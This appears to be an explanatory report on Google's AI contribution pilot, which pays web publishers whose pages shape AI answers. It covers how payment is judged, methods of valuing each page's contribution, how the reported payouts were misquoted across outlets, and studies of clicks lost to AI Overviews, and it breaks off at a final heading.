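# Google's AI contribution pilot: what it pays publishers and how they responded

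## The pilot, the AI products it covers and how web publishers earn money

Google's AI contribution pilot pays selected websites when their pages contribute significantly to answers in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app. Publishers join the pilot and follow their earnings in Search Console, Google's free dashboard for website owners. By late September 2026 Google was paying roughly 100 publishers, according to *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*, an article in The Information, a subscription technology news service. The payments drew attention because they varied widely. *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026) quoted the article's figures: several small and midsize sites received payments worth less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue, while one publisher that had joined early was earning more than $1 million a year.

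Two years before the pilot, in October 2024, Google brought ads in AI Overviews to American mobile users. A spokesperson said then that the company would not share the ad revenue with publishers whose material the summaries cite, Fortune (2024) reported. It is unclear whether the pilot reverses that refusal, because participants get no breakdown of how Google calculates their payments and cannot tell whether the money is related to the ads that run beside the answers.

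### What the three products do with a web page

AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google places above or among ordinary search results. At a demonstration for reporters in 2024, Google staff searched for how to get a grass stain out of jeans, and the page showed instructions followed by ads for two laundry brands. Someone who wants only the instructions does not need to open any of the sites that explain the same thing. AI Mode goes further by offering a conversational form of search, which answers in text with links and lets the user ask follow-up questions. The Gemini app is Google's general chatbot. It is separate from Search, and people also use it for tasks such as drafting and summarising.

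The pilot covers grounding, the process by which these products use the web to answer a question. The software fetches pages that seem relevant to the question and adds their text to the language model's input, and the model then writes its answer. Grounding differs from training, in which a developer adjusts a model on a huge body of text long before anyone uses it. Grounding gives the model information from after its training, such as this morning's news or last week's price change, and text to check claims against. Under the pilot, Google pays only for pages that significantly shape the answer.

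Google told British lawmakers that it was willing to pay for access to content but not for training on it, and declined to define AI Overviews as a use of journalism that calls for compensation, according to the trade publication Digiday. A voluntary test is compatible with that position because Google can pay a publisher for helping to ground an AI Overview without accepting that it owes the publisher anything.

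Publishers can also refuse some of these uses. The Google-Extended setting lets a site keep its content from being used to train future Gemini models or to ground answers in the Gemini app. Erickson, Google's vice president for government affairs, wrote in the policy post *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem* that the company had only recently added separate controls for AI answers in Search, and that it does not use these settings to rank non-AI results. Before these controls, publishers were in a weak position to ask for payment, because they could not block Google's AI crawlers without losing visibility in search. Ponsford (2025) reported in *Google announces AI deals with publishers* that this restriction was still in place in December 2025 and that the EU was investigating it.

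The pilot is part of Search Console, a Google tool that shows website owners which searches brought up their pages and how often people clicked. Google has been adding figures on how pages appear in AI answers, and members of the pilot also get a panel showing a monthly sum of money.

### How a search visit turns into income

Most free websites depend on advertising, and their ad revenue is roughly proportional to the number of visits they get. A reader opens a page or two, each page shows several ads, and advertisers pay a small amount for every thousand ads shown. Publishers often combine these figures into revenue per thousand visits, which they use to estimate how much money they gain or lose when traffic changes.

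As a hypothetical example, a recipe site gets 100,000 visits a month. The average visitor opens 1.5 pages with four ads on each, and so sees six ads. If advertisers pay $2.50 per thousand ads, a thousand visits earn 6 × $2.50 = $15, and the site earns $1,500 a month. If 60,000 of the visits come from Google Search, $900 of that income depends on Google. If a quarter of those searchers then start reading the AI answer instead of visiting the site, it loses 15,000 visits and $225 a month. By comparison, 0.1% of the site's original $1,500 in advertising revenue would be $1.50. Real rates differ a good deal by subject, country and season, but the calculation is the same.

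The site's costs barely fall when it loses visits. A recipe takes as long to test and photograph for 85,000 visits as for 100,000, so most of the lost $225 comes out of the owner's profit. The usual alternatives also depend on visits, since a site needs readers to arrive before it can earn commission on a recommended pan or turn casual visitors into subscribers.

For most of the web's history, this dependence on Google looked like a fair exchange, because Google copied pages into its index and sent readers back through links. Fortune (2025) reported that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, called the Google of that period a "great patron" of the internet and argued that AI "answer engines" now make it hard for sites to draw traffic. Google says its AI search tools create new opportunities for people to discover content and businesses. Erickson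 said Google's products send websites billions of clicks a day. Even if that total is right, it does not show which sites get the clicks or how many they got before.

Google is also much larger than the publishers. Ponsford put its online advertising income in the United Kingdom alone at £20 billion a year or more, around ten times what all professional online publishers there earn from advertising combined. A sum that would rescue a small publisher would be negligible to Google, which is partly why publishers attach so much significance to how small some of the payments are.

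### From an unexplained help page to about 100 publishers

Google started the test quietly. A person close to the company told The Information in September 2026 that testing had begun less than a year before, meaning autumn 2025 at the earliest.

The first public sign of the pilot came on 13 April 2026, in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Testing AI Contribution Report* (2026). The site, which covers the search industry daily, had found links in Google's support pages to an "AI contribution pilot". It reasonably assumed that this was a new traffic report, and did not guess that it involved money. Microsoft's Bing already gave website owners figures on how its AI answers used their pages, and in February John Mueller of Google had been teasingly vague about whether Google might do the same. Search Engine Roundtable therefore expected counts of citations and cited pages, doubted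 that there would be any data on clicks, and asked readers for screenshots.

Google itself referred to the scheme publicly in June, in one sentence of Erickson's policy post. Under a heading about new partnership models, he wrote that Google was "piloting a new way to partner with websites" whose content helps keep AI answers fresh and factual through grounding. He did not name the programme or mention payment, although he explicitly stated that Google pays in the items on either side, which cover news partnerships and buying specialised content.

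The payments became public on 14 September. In *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, Davies and Guaglione (2026) reported in Digiday that members see a monthly earnings figure with some history and can leave at any time. They reported that Google bases payment on its own judgement of a page's value to the answer rather than how often it uses the page. They also wrote that Google had avoided the large lump-sum deals that OpenAI and others had made with big news companies. Google confirmed the programme to them, described it as an early-stage pilot for learning how best to reward high-quality content, and referred them to the June post.

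The same morning, *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI* (Schwartz, 2026) connected Digiday's account with the links Schwartz's site had found in April. Schwartz still could not open Google's help document because he was not a member. Publishers outside the pilot know its rules from the screenshots and extracts journalists have published.

Digiday could establish only that Google had approached "at least dozens" of publishers. About two weeks later, The Information estimated that Google was paying roughly 100. The two figures count different things, so the higher one isn't evidence that the pilot grew. The figure of 100 appears in many reports, but it has less support than that suggests. Keys (2026), in *Google pays some news publishers as AI-generated results dominate search*, repeated it from an earlier report, and Schwartz took it from The Information,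 whose sources were unnamed people familiar with the tests. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Pilot Pays Some Sites Under 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*, also relied on another outlet's report for the payouts. Google has confirmed that the pilot exists, but no number of participants from the company is on record.

The general makeup of the pilot's membership is clearer than the details. Davies and Guaglione found that the pilot had spread far beyond news, although the headline of Keys's article refers to news publishers. They also found that it appealed more to small and midsize publishers than to large ones.

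News searches up to early December 2026 found no reports that Google had expanded the pilot, changed its terms or closed it. The latest reports on it date from 1 October. It therefore appears to remain what Google called it in September, an early-stage test with a limited membership. The lack of news is weak evidence, though, because Google ran the pilot for months before anyone outside it understood what it was, and could expand or change it just as quietly.

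### Google's other payments to publishers

Google's News AI pilot is separate from the AI contribution pilot, though their similar names make them easy to confuse. On 15 October, Google reported that 400 publications were participating in the News AI pilot, in *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026). Google runs at least two more schemes that pay news publishers, both older and with many more members.

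| Programme | Who takes part | What Google pays for | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI contribution pilot | Selected websites, in news and other fields | Significant contribution to an AI answer | Roughly 100 publishers, September 2026 (The Information) |
| News AI pilot | News publications with commercial agreements | Extra content rights, special delivery of content, work on AI features | More than 200 publications in June 2026 (Erickson); 400 in October (Google) |
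| Extended News Previews | European press publications | Display of press content in Search, AI features included | More than 5,500 publications (Erickson) |
| News Showcase | News publishers in 33 countries | Nominally, visibility on Google News | More than 2,800 partners (Erickson) |

The News AI pilot began in December 2025. Before that, Google had been looking for about 20 national news organisations for an AI project, according to MediaPost's *Google Seeks News Publishers For AI Initiative*. The first partners Ponsford listed included *Der Spiegel*, *El País*, *The Guardian*, *The Times of India* and *The Washington Post*. Google worked with them to test AI-written article overviews on their Google News pages, as well as audio briefings. The Associated Press, Yonhap and other organisations supplied up-to-date information for the Gemini app. Ponsford noticed that Google avoided the word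 "licensing" and described the payments as covering display rights and ways of delivering content, such as a direct data feed. That fits what the company told British lawmakers about paying for access.

Google has not disclosed what these partners receive, as PPC Land noted. It is also unclear how much they give in return. According to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training*, The Information reported in June 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Google was asking participating publishers for broad rights over how it uses their content. When the programme grew in October, MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) described the payments as covering the delivery of content and its use in developing new AI features.

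A news company in the News AI pilot has a commercial agreement with Google for named rights and services. A publisher in the AI contribution pilot instead accepts a set of programme terms in Search Console and can cancel there at any time. Google then decides what the publisher's pages were worth each month. The two programmes overlap in one product, the Gemini app, so an answer there might draw on both a news agency's paid feed and a page from a small site in the contribution pilot.

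Extended News Previews comes closest to the contribution pilot in what it covers, because it already pays for press content that appears in AI answers within Search. Under it, Google can pay a European newspaper for showing an extract from its article whether or not the extract influenced the answer, whereas payment in the contribution pilot depends entirely on that influence.

Payments from News Showcase, which began in 2020, are the least closely tied to any particular use of an article. Google has paid out at least $1 billion through the scheme. Ponsford wrote that many in the industry see it as an exercise in goodwill and lobbying, whatever publishers nominally provide in return.

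## What Google's own documents say earns a payment

According to the pilot's help document, which Schwartz quoted in September, a web page can earn money only for contributing to an AI answer during the phase when it can influence what the software writes. Google may also use web pages after the software has produced a response, either to confirm facts or to attach them as links, but it does not pay for these uses.

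The rule is stricter than Google's public description of the pilot. In both Erickson's June post and a policy paper quoted by the trade publication Press Gazette, the company referred to websites whose content "meaningfully contributes to the freshness and factuality" of AI answers. That phrase could cover a page that backs up a date in an answer, but under the help document the page earns nothing if Google consults it only after the answer exists. Google also wrote in the policy paper that deals over "specialised, non-public" content were the most likely to be sustainable, whereas the pilot pays for ordinary web pages.

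### One question, from search to links

The sequence below shows how AI Mode might answer someone who asks whether choux pastry works with gluten-free flour. It combines Google's guide for website owners, which describes grounding, with the help document, which adds a step for confirming facts. The real software may merge or repeat steps.

| Stage | What happens in the example | Can a page earn? |
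|---|---|---|
| Search | Google's ranking systems find relevant pages in the index | No |
| Fetching | The software adds the text of five pages to the model's input | Not for this alone |
| Writing | The model recommends an extra egg white, a tip from a small recipe site's own tests | Yes, if Google judges the influence significant |
| Checking | The software compares the oven temperature in the answer with a cookery school's page | No |
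| Linking | The software attaches a link to a food magazine | No |

Only the recipe site has a clear claim to payment here, and under the rule's wording it would have that claim even if the answer didn't link to it. The magazine may gain a visitor and some advertising income, but no contribution payment. Schwartz later wrote that payments supposedly depend on how much each source contributes, "such as what Google cites". But a citation is poor evidence that a source has earned a payment if Google can add it after the model has written the answer.

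The help text covers pages that confirm a fact but doesn't mention pages that correct one, which makes some cases hard to classify. For example, the cookery school's page might give a lower oven temperature, leading the software to rewrite the sentence and change the answer.

If Google applies the rule as written, information that the model lacks should earn more than information it already has. The usual oven temperature for choux probably appeared many times in the model's training data, so a fetched page that repeats it may not change the answer. An unusual tip is much more likely to change it. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* summarises the company's general advice on appearing in AI answers, which also favours "unique, non-commodity content" but does not concern payment.

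### What a member sees and controls

Once a publisher has accepted the programme terms and entered its payment details, it can see its monthly earnings and the money Google has sent to its bank in Search Console. According to the help document, the two amounts may differ because of tax deductions or local payment thresholds, which are minimum balances a publisher has to reach before it receives a transfer.

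Payment thresholds matter most to the smallest earners. If the minimum were $100, a site earning $8 a month would wait thirteen months for its first transfer. The help text that Schwartz reproduced includes no amounts. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* that members also find it difficult to track their payments from month to month in the panel.

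Search Console gives some websites much more detail about how often they appear in AI answers. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced figures on impressions, the number of times a site's pages appeared in AI features. Owners can break these down by page, country, device and date, down to the hour. A pilot member with access to both tools still can't calculate a price per impression by dividing earnings by impressions, because an impression can come from a link that earns nothing. The impressions also cover only Search and Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, while members can earn from the Gemini app too.

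Members can leave the pilot at any time, but Google does not promise in its help text to stop using their pages when they do. A publisher that leaves and changes nothing else will therefore probably go on helping to ground AI answers, unpaid, as publishers outside the pilot already do. Google has been testing a separate switch, at first with some website owners in the United Kingdom, that keeps a site out of AI Overviews and AI Mode and stops Google from using the site to ground their answers. An owner who uses it gives up any visits from those features and still needs Google-Extended to cover the Gemini app.

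### What Google leaves out

Google has not disclosed how it measures influence or how much counts as "significant". It also has not disclosed what it pays for a contribution, or whether that amount varies by product, country or subject. Members get no breakdown by page or question.

Without these details, a member can learn little from the monthly figure. A $30 payment could be for 3,000 contributions at a cent each or 30 at a dollar each. If the figure falls to $15 the next month, people may have asked fewer questions about the site's subject, Google may have found a better page elsewhere, or the rate may have changed. Schwartz reported that participants told The Information their payments rise and fall without a stated reason.

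It is also unclear whether Google pays a set price per contribution or divides a fixed budget among members. With a fixed budget, a site's earnings would fall as other publishers joined, even if its pages influenced as many answers as before.

### Why contribution is hard to measure

Publishing the formula would not settle what a fair formula is. In a hypothetical example, which is not Google's method, an answer worth 10 points to the reader draws on three pages. Pages A and B supply the same fact, worth 4 points, and only page C supplies another fact, worth 6.

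Removing one page at a time and measuring how much value the answer loses undervalues pages that duplicate each other. Removing C lowers the answer's value by 6 points. Removing only A or only B changes nothing, because the other page still supplies the same fact. The test therefore credits C with 6 points and A and B with 0, leaving 4 points unassigned, even though the answer would lose those 4 points if both A and B disappeared. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) uses a similar pair of duplicates to argue against this kind of test.

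They prefer the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what a group has produced together. It supposes that the pages arrive one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages the result over every possible order. For page *i* among *n* pages, the formula is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where the sum runs over all the orders, P is the set of pages that arrive before *i*, and v is the value of the answer that a set of pages can support. Three pages can arrive in six orders. A comes before B in three of them and adds 4 points each time; in the other three it adds nothing. Its average is (3 × 4 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 2, and B's is the same. C adds 6 in every order. The credits of 2, 2 and 6 use up all 10 points.

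The result still depends on what the payer wants to reward. A payer might give the whole value of a fact to the page that published it first, treat an incomplete answer as worthless, or pay every page the same amount.

| Rule | Page A | Page B | Page C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one page at a time | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Shapley value, each fact useful by itself | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| First publisher takes all (here A) | 4 | 0 | 6 |
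| Shapley value, incomplete answer worthless | 1.67 | 1.67 | 6.67 |
| Equal share per page | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Page A's credit ranges from 0 to 4 although neither the page nor the answer changes. A publisher that earns nothing in the pilot can't tell whether its page wasn't useful or another page contained the same fact.

### Tests on real questions

Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, tested three rules on news questions: sharing a fact's value equally among its publishers, paying only the first publisher, and treating an incomplete answer as worthless. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, which has its own marketplace for paying publishers. They used 1,974 questions about the war between Iran and the United States that people asked a major search engine during one hour in June 2026. A language model split the articles into facts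 and comments and merged those that matched across publishers. The average answer cited about 11 of these facts and comments.

The choice of rule mattered only when the researchers looked for duplicates beyond the pages retrieved for each question. Within those pages, 86.2% of the cited facts and comments seemed to come from a single publisher, and all three rules produced almost identical payments. Across the whole collection, only 27.2% seemed to, and the average cited fact or comment had 22.4 publishers. An equal split among 22 publishers gives each less than a twentieth of a fact's value.

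Established outlets with large newsrooms received 41.9% of the total under equal sharing and between 46.3% and 49.6% when the first publisher took everything. But that rule left 34.6% of contributing publishers with nothing and relied on patchy publication times. Under it, one specialised information site jumped from 95th place to 4th, probably because of how its timestamps sorted and not because it had broken any news.

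These results matter for the pilot because Google may be judging influence only among the pages it fetched for each answer. If so, most contributions will look unique, and Google will be unable to tell the site that found something out from those that copied it. Google could also check its index of the web, but it has not disclosed whether it does. Heavy news coverage also produces unusually many duplicates, so a site about an obscure hobby would probably share its facts with far fewer others.

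Measuring contribution more carefully also costs more. Ye and Yoganarasimhan calculated exact Shapley values for 48 questions about products on Amazon, each answered from eight customer reviews. This cost about $1.30 a question, because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had to summarise all 255 combinations of the eight reviews and score each summary four times. The researchers also compared cheaper rules with the exact values. On average, equal shares were off by 158%, and shares weighted by each review's relevance to the question were off by 32%.

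Those two percentages exaggerate the difference between the rules. In points, the rules missed by almost the same amount, 0.33 and 0.34, when the average review was worth 1.08. Equal sharing presumably looks much worse as a percentage because it gives a full share to reviews worth almost nothing. The benchmark also depends on an AI model's ratings of the summaries, so the errors measure distance from one definition of fairness. By grouping similar reviews, the researchers cut the average error to 26% with about a fiftieth of the full computation, or to 12% with three-fifths of it.

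*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) describes a method that needs less computation. An AI model breaks the finished answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point, and ordinary arithmetic turns those scores into credit for each source. On three sets of test questions, with six candidate sources per question, the method identified the sources that human annotators had marked as relevant about as well as the exact calculation did, with less than 6% as much text processing.

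That saving would create a problem under Google's rule, which pays for pages that influence an answer and excludes those that only confirm it. Patel and colleagues score sources against an answer that already exists, so a page that merely agrees with the answer can score as highly as the page the model took it from. To tell the two apart, Google would need some record of how the model used each page, or it would have to generate the answer again without the page, which requires the extra computation that their method avoids.

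## What participants report being paid

Every payout figure in the coverage of the pilot comes from one article that The Information published on 29 September 2026. Its reporters, Alix Coutures and Catherine Perloff, relied on unnamed sources, including some at publishers in the pilot. Schwartz quoted the article's main passages the next morning, and the table below is based on his quotations.

| Who | Payment | Share of the publisher's income | Who gave the figure |
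|---|---|---|---|
| Several small to midsize blogs and websites | No dollar amount | Less than 0.1% of advertising revenue | People familiar with the payouts |
| Smaller sites | Less than $1,000 over several months | No comparison | People familiar with the programme |
| One publisher that joined a few months earlier | About $50,000 to $60,000 so far | Not much of its business | The publisher itself |
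| One publisher that joined early | More than $1 million a year | "a bigger slice of its revenue" | People familiar with the programme |

It is unclear whether these sums are earnings shown in Search Console or bank transfers. Payment thresholds can delay transfers to the smallest sites.

### What 0.1% comes to in dollars

Several sites received less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue, which is under $1 for every $1,000 earned. At that rate, a blog with $5,000 a month in ad revenue would get less than $5 a month, and a midsize site with $200,000 would get less than $200. The actual sums could be much lower.

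If both figures come from the same sites, "less than $1,000" could make the payments sound much larger than they were. Suppose that "several months" means four. To collect $1,000 in that time and stay below 0.1%, a site would need more than $1 million in ad revenue, far more than a small blog earns. The blog with $5,000 a month would get less than $20 in total.

A share of ad revenue is only a rough measure of how well Google pays, because it also depends on how a site makes its money. If Google pays two sites $50 a month each, the payment is 0.05% of ad revenue for a site that sells $100,000 of advertising a month, but 1% for a site that sells $5,000 and earns most of its money from subscriptions. The other comparisons in the table don't use ad revenue. The publisher with $50,000 to $60,000 was describing its business as a whole, and the $1 million is a share of "revenue", which may include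 subscriptions, events or sales commission.

### The same payments per month

The reported amounts cover different lengths of time, so monthly rates are easier to compare. The early participant's more than $1 million a year is over $83,000 a month. If "a few months" means three to five, the later participant's $50,000 to $60,000 averages between $10,000 and $20,000 a month. Smaller sites that received less than $1,000 over four months averaged under $250. On that assumption, the early participant earns at least four times as much per month as the later one and more than 330 times as much as the smaller sites.

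The $1 million a year has to be a projection, because Google had been testing the pilot for less than a year when the article appeared. A publisher earning at that rate for eight months would have received about $670,000.

Payments rise and fall from month to month and Google doesn't explain why, so a yearly projection based on two good months could be far too high. In a video recap, Schwartz illustrated the swings with payments of $500 one month, a few thousand dollars the next and $10 after that. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, an article for the marketing news site PPC Land, that those numbers were hypothetical, so they aren't evidence of how large the real swings are.

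### Which sites earn more

Rijo, citing The Information, reported that sites about niche subjects with committed readers, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more. Abu-Fadel added that these subjects have less competing coverage. That would fit Google's payment rule, which should favour pages with information the model lacks. For example, only two or three sites may explain how to unlock a hidden ending in a game released last week.

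Demand could explain the pattern too. Players ask many specific questions while they play, so a gaming site might contribute to many answers even if Google paid it no more per answer than it pays a recipe site. Large gaming sites also cover every major release, so competition is probably thin only on particular questions. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how many answers each site influenced, which members can't see.

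It is unclear whether the pattern means that niche sites earn more in dollars or as a share of their ad revenue, and how many sites it is based on. It covers only publishers that Google selected and that agreed to take part, and several larger ones declined.

Publisher size alone probably does not explain why payments vary so much. If it did, Google would pay every publisher about the same percentage of its ad revenue. At 0.1%, the publisher receiving $1 million would need $1 billion in ad revenue, as Rijo calculated, and very few web publishers sell that much advertising. If its ad revenue were $50 million, the payment would be 2% of that, more than twenty times the share that the small and midsize sites received.

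That publisher also joined early. More time in the pilot would not by itself raise a yearly rate, but Google may have first invited the sites whose pages its AI products used most. It may also have offered early members better terms, although there is no evidence that it did. The publisher is anonymous, so outsiders cannot check its size or subject.

### One article behind the coverage

By 1 October, at least eight other outlets had written about the payouts. Some named The Information as their source, but *Here's how much Google is testing paying web publishers* (Schoon, 2026), on the technology site 9to5Google, credited only "a new report", as did Southern in Search Engine Journal. The 0.1% figure that appears on several of these sites comes from a single piece of reporting.

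In his headline, Southern wrote only that the pilot pays "some sites" under 0.1%. In his summary of the new report, he wrote that payments vary widely and that some participants cannot tell how Google calculates them. Both points were already in The Information's article.

According to Abu-Fadel, publishers told the technology site Ars Technica that the monthly payments were confusing to track and that Google had not made clear what counts as a meaningful contribution. Ars Technica may have interviewed these publishers itself. But Abu-Fadel's article is an AI-written draft that she edited, and The Information had collected a similar complaint about unexplained payments, so the article may credit the interviews to the wrong outlet. Either way, the comments are about how Google explains the payments and do not confirm any amount.

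Digiday reported separately on the pilot two weeks before The Information did. Digital Matters' *Google's AI Contribution Pilot* (2026) relayed comments that two anonymous publishing executives had made to Digiday. One called the early payments "peanuts" beside advertising revenue, and the other said "lowball numbers" did not make joining worthwhile. These comments give some support to the low end of The Information's range, but neither executive named a sum, and the same people may have spoken to both outlets. The executive who mentioned lowball numbers may not have joined the pilot. The two larger figures, $50,000 to $60,000 and more than $1 million, have no comparable support.

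The sources may also have had reason to emphasise one end of the range. A publisher hoping for a better offer benefits if the payments look small, while someone close to Google might prefer to mention the member earning $1 million. In the passages Schwartz quoted, The Information did not say where the "people familiar" with the programme worked. Only the figure of $50,000 to $60,000 came directly from the publisher that received the money.

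Members' Search Console panels contain better evidence, and Davies and Guaglione saw screenshots of one. A few members could resolve much of the uncertainty about the range by publishing their panels alongside their ad revenue.

### How the figures changed in retelling

Several writers changed the figures when they repeated them. The table compares their versions with the original, including one from *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026), a post on the technology discussion site Slashdot.

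| The Information's report | Later version |
|---|---|
| Several small to midsize sites get less than 0.1% of ad revenue | About 100 publishers get 0.1% (Schwartz, headline) |
| One publisher earns more than $1 million a year; other, smaller sites earned less than $1,000 | One publisher got a $1 million deal but earned less than $1,000 (Schwartz) |
| Smaller sites earned less than $1,000 over several months | A few publications get well under $1,000 a month (Keys) |
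| One publisher earned $50,000 to $60,000 | "Smaller publications" earned about that much (Keys) |
| One publisher is earning at a rate of more than $1 million a year | One publisher earned more than $1 million over a year (Slashdot) |
| People familiar with the payouts put them at less than 0.1% | Publishers themselves put them at roughly 0.1% (Abu-Fadel) |

Schwartz's errors make the pilot look worse for publishers. His headline presents the experience of several sites as the result for the whole programme, and in the video he called 0.1% the average. His sentence about the $1 million deal could lead readers to think that Google promised a publisher that sum and then paid it very little. The quotation directly below it shows that the two sums belong to different publishers.

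Keys's version, in The Desk, instead makes the pay look higher. A limit of $1,000 a month allows up to $12,000 a year, whereas $1,000 over four months allows only $3,000. He also wrote that a "large publication" had earned the $1 million, although the passage Schwartz quoted does not mention that publisher's size. Together with his line that smaller publications earned $50,000 to $60,000, this suggests that payouts rise with a publisher's size and that a typical small one gets tens of thousands of dollars. An owner who joined expecting that would probably be disappointed.

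Slashdot's change is smaller but creates an impossible timeline, since the pilot had not been running for a year. The post also linked The Information's figure of around 100 publishers to Digiday's article, which could confirm only "at least dozens". The link makes it look as if a second newsroom had found the same number.

Abu-Fadel's version makes the evidence look firmer than it is. "Roughly 0.1%" suggests a measured value, while "less than" allows for anything down to zero. Her version also credits the publishers themselves, which makes a second-hand account look first-hand. Her article took the figures from Ars Technica, which had taken them from The Information.

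Rijo corrected Schwartz's use of the 0.1% figure but made one claim slightly stronger himself, describing the $1 million as a "meaningful slice" of the early participant's revenue. In the passage Schwartz quoted, the slice is only "bigger", and this comes just after a publisher says its own payments don't represent much of its business, so the early participant's slice could still be fairly small.

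### The average, the total and the rate per answer

The Information described perhaps ten of the roughly 100 publishers, depending on what "several" means, so its figures cannot be used to calculate an average, a median or Google's total spending. The two hypothetical pilots below both fit the reported payouts. In each, $150,000 a year is roughly the rate for the publisher that joined a few months earlier, and $2,000 a year is a possible rate for the smaller sites.

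| | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers earning $1 million a year | 1 | 1 |
| Publishers earning $150,000 a year | 9 | 59 |
| Publishers earning $2,000 a year | 90 | 40 |
| Google's total spending per year | $2.53 million | $9.93 million |
| Average per publisher | $25,300 | $99,300 |
| Median publisher | $2,000 | $150,000 |

Google spends about four times as much in Pilot B as in Pilot A, but the median publisher earns 75 times as much. In Pilot A, one publisher collects about 40% of the money, so the average payment is more than twelve times what most members get. A reporter who knew only Google's total spending could calculate the average but not what a typical member earned.

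The true total could also lie outside this range. The quoted passages do not rule out that another publisher earns more than the early participant, and a single member earning $5 million a year would triple the total in Pilot A. The range does not measure what Google has paid so far, because publishers joined at different times and most have probably been members for only part of the test.

Members can't work out the rate per answer from the payouts either, so a low payout does not show that Google pays a site a low rate. If a small site earned $100 in a month from 1,000 answers and a large publisher earned $83,000 from 8.3 million, the small site would get ten cents an answer and the large publisher one cent, even though the large publisher's payment was 830 times as big. Google could equally be paying more per answer to the publisher that earns the most. If Search Console showed the number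 of paid contributions beside the monthly sum, members could begin to check the rate.

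## What measurements show about clicks and visits lost to AI Overviews

An AI Overview roughly halves clicks on the first ordinary search result. In the best experiment so far, Overviews reduced clicks to all outside websites by almost 40%. Both figures apply only to searches that show an Overview. A site's total loss is smaller because many searches still don't show one. It is also harder to measure because search traffic changes for other reasons too.

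### Results pages with and without an Overview

The Desk reported figures for the United States in July 2026 from Advanced Web Ranking, which sells software for tracking search rankings. The first ordinary result had a click-through rate of 20.02% on pages without an AI Overview and 9.69% on pages with one, 52% lower. Overviews appeared on 43% of desktop results pages.

These rates are based on real impressions and clicks, taken from anonymised Search Console data. According to Advanced Web Ranking's *Google Organic CTR Study*, the company checks each results page in its monthly sample for an Overview and then compares the average click-through rate at each of the top 20 positions.

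The gap does not isolate the effect of Overviews, because Google does not add them to searches at random. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared on 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions and on 9.5% of the others. Someone who asks when the clocks change may not click on anything, with or without an Overview, while someone who types the name of a shop almost always clicks.

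A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 questions and 1,000 other searches, people click the first result on 10% of the questions and 30% of the others, whether or not they see an Overview. At the rates Xu and colleagues found, Google would show Overviews on 647 of the questions and 95 of the others. People would then click the first result on 12.6% of pages with an Overview and 24.4% of pages without one, so Overviews would seem to nearly halve clicks even though they had no effect.

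Advanced Web Ranking also lets readers compare searches with the same broad purpose, such as finding information or buying something, which removes part of the problem. But "finding information" includes both looking up the date of a holiday and learning how to rewire a lamp, and a short summary is much more likely to be enough for the first.

*AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*, a study by Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, examines search terms that produced an Overview in December 2025 but not in December 2023. The first result's click-through rate on these terms fell from 7.26% to 1.57%, a drop of 78%. Over the same two years, the rate for informational searches without Overviews fell from 7.57% to 3.89%. Ahrefs assumed that without Overviews the first group's rate would have fallen in the same proportion, to 3.73%, and attributed only the further drop from 3.73% to 1.57%, or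 58%, to Overviews. This adjustment improves the comparison, but it fails if other changes to the results page affected one group more than the other.

In the United Kingdom, the search analytics company Authoritas found that AI Overviews cut publishers' clicks per search by almost 50%, as Brooker (2025) reported in *AI Overviews cutting publisher clickthrough rates by 50%, new report finds*. The study was part of a legal complaint about AI Overviews to the competition regulator, so its backers had an interest in showing a large loss.

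Click-through rates also vary too much from month to month for any single month's figure to be treated as typical. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews CTR shows early signs of recovery* cites data from the marketing agency Seer Interactive showing that click-through on searches with Overviews rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026. Advanced Web Ranking's *Google CTR Stats* shows desktop rates for the first five results rising by a combined 10.54 percentage points in early 2026, while the first result on mobile lost 2.20 points. *Google Position 1 CTR fell 44% in 2026* (Goodwin, 2026) then reported a study in which the first result's rate had fallen by 88% on desktop but only 3% on mobile, leaving the second desktop result with a higher rate than the first. Readers' habits are unlikely to have changed that much on one device alone. A new page layout or a change in how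 Google counts positions may explain part of the desktop drop.

### Pew's browsing panel

In March 2025, 900 US adults let software record their browsing for a study by Pew Research Center, an American research organisation (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*). They made 91,121 visits to Google search pages, and about 18% of the searches produced an Overview.

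People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link cited in the Overview on about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an Overview and 16% of pages without one.

The researchers then used a statistical model to account for the length and wording of each search and for each person's tendency to click. For a simple search that was not a question, the odds of a click were still about half as high when an Overview was present. The gap was somewhat smaller for longer searches. Chapekis and colleagues do not claim that Overviews caused the difference, because two people can type similar words and want different things.

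The main weakness in the data is that Pew repeated the searches on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the panel had made them, to see which ones produced Overviews. RevScope's *Google's AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by 40%* (2026) cites the data company DataForSEO, which found Overviews on 14.67% of its tracked search terms in March and 17.63% in April. Pew therefore probably counted some searches as having an Overview when the panellist had not seen one. Such mistakes usually make the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is.

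### An experiment that hid Overviews

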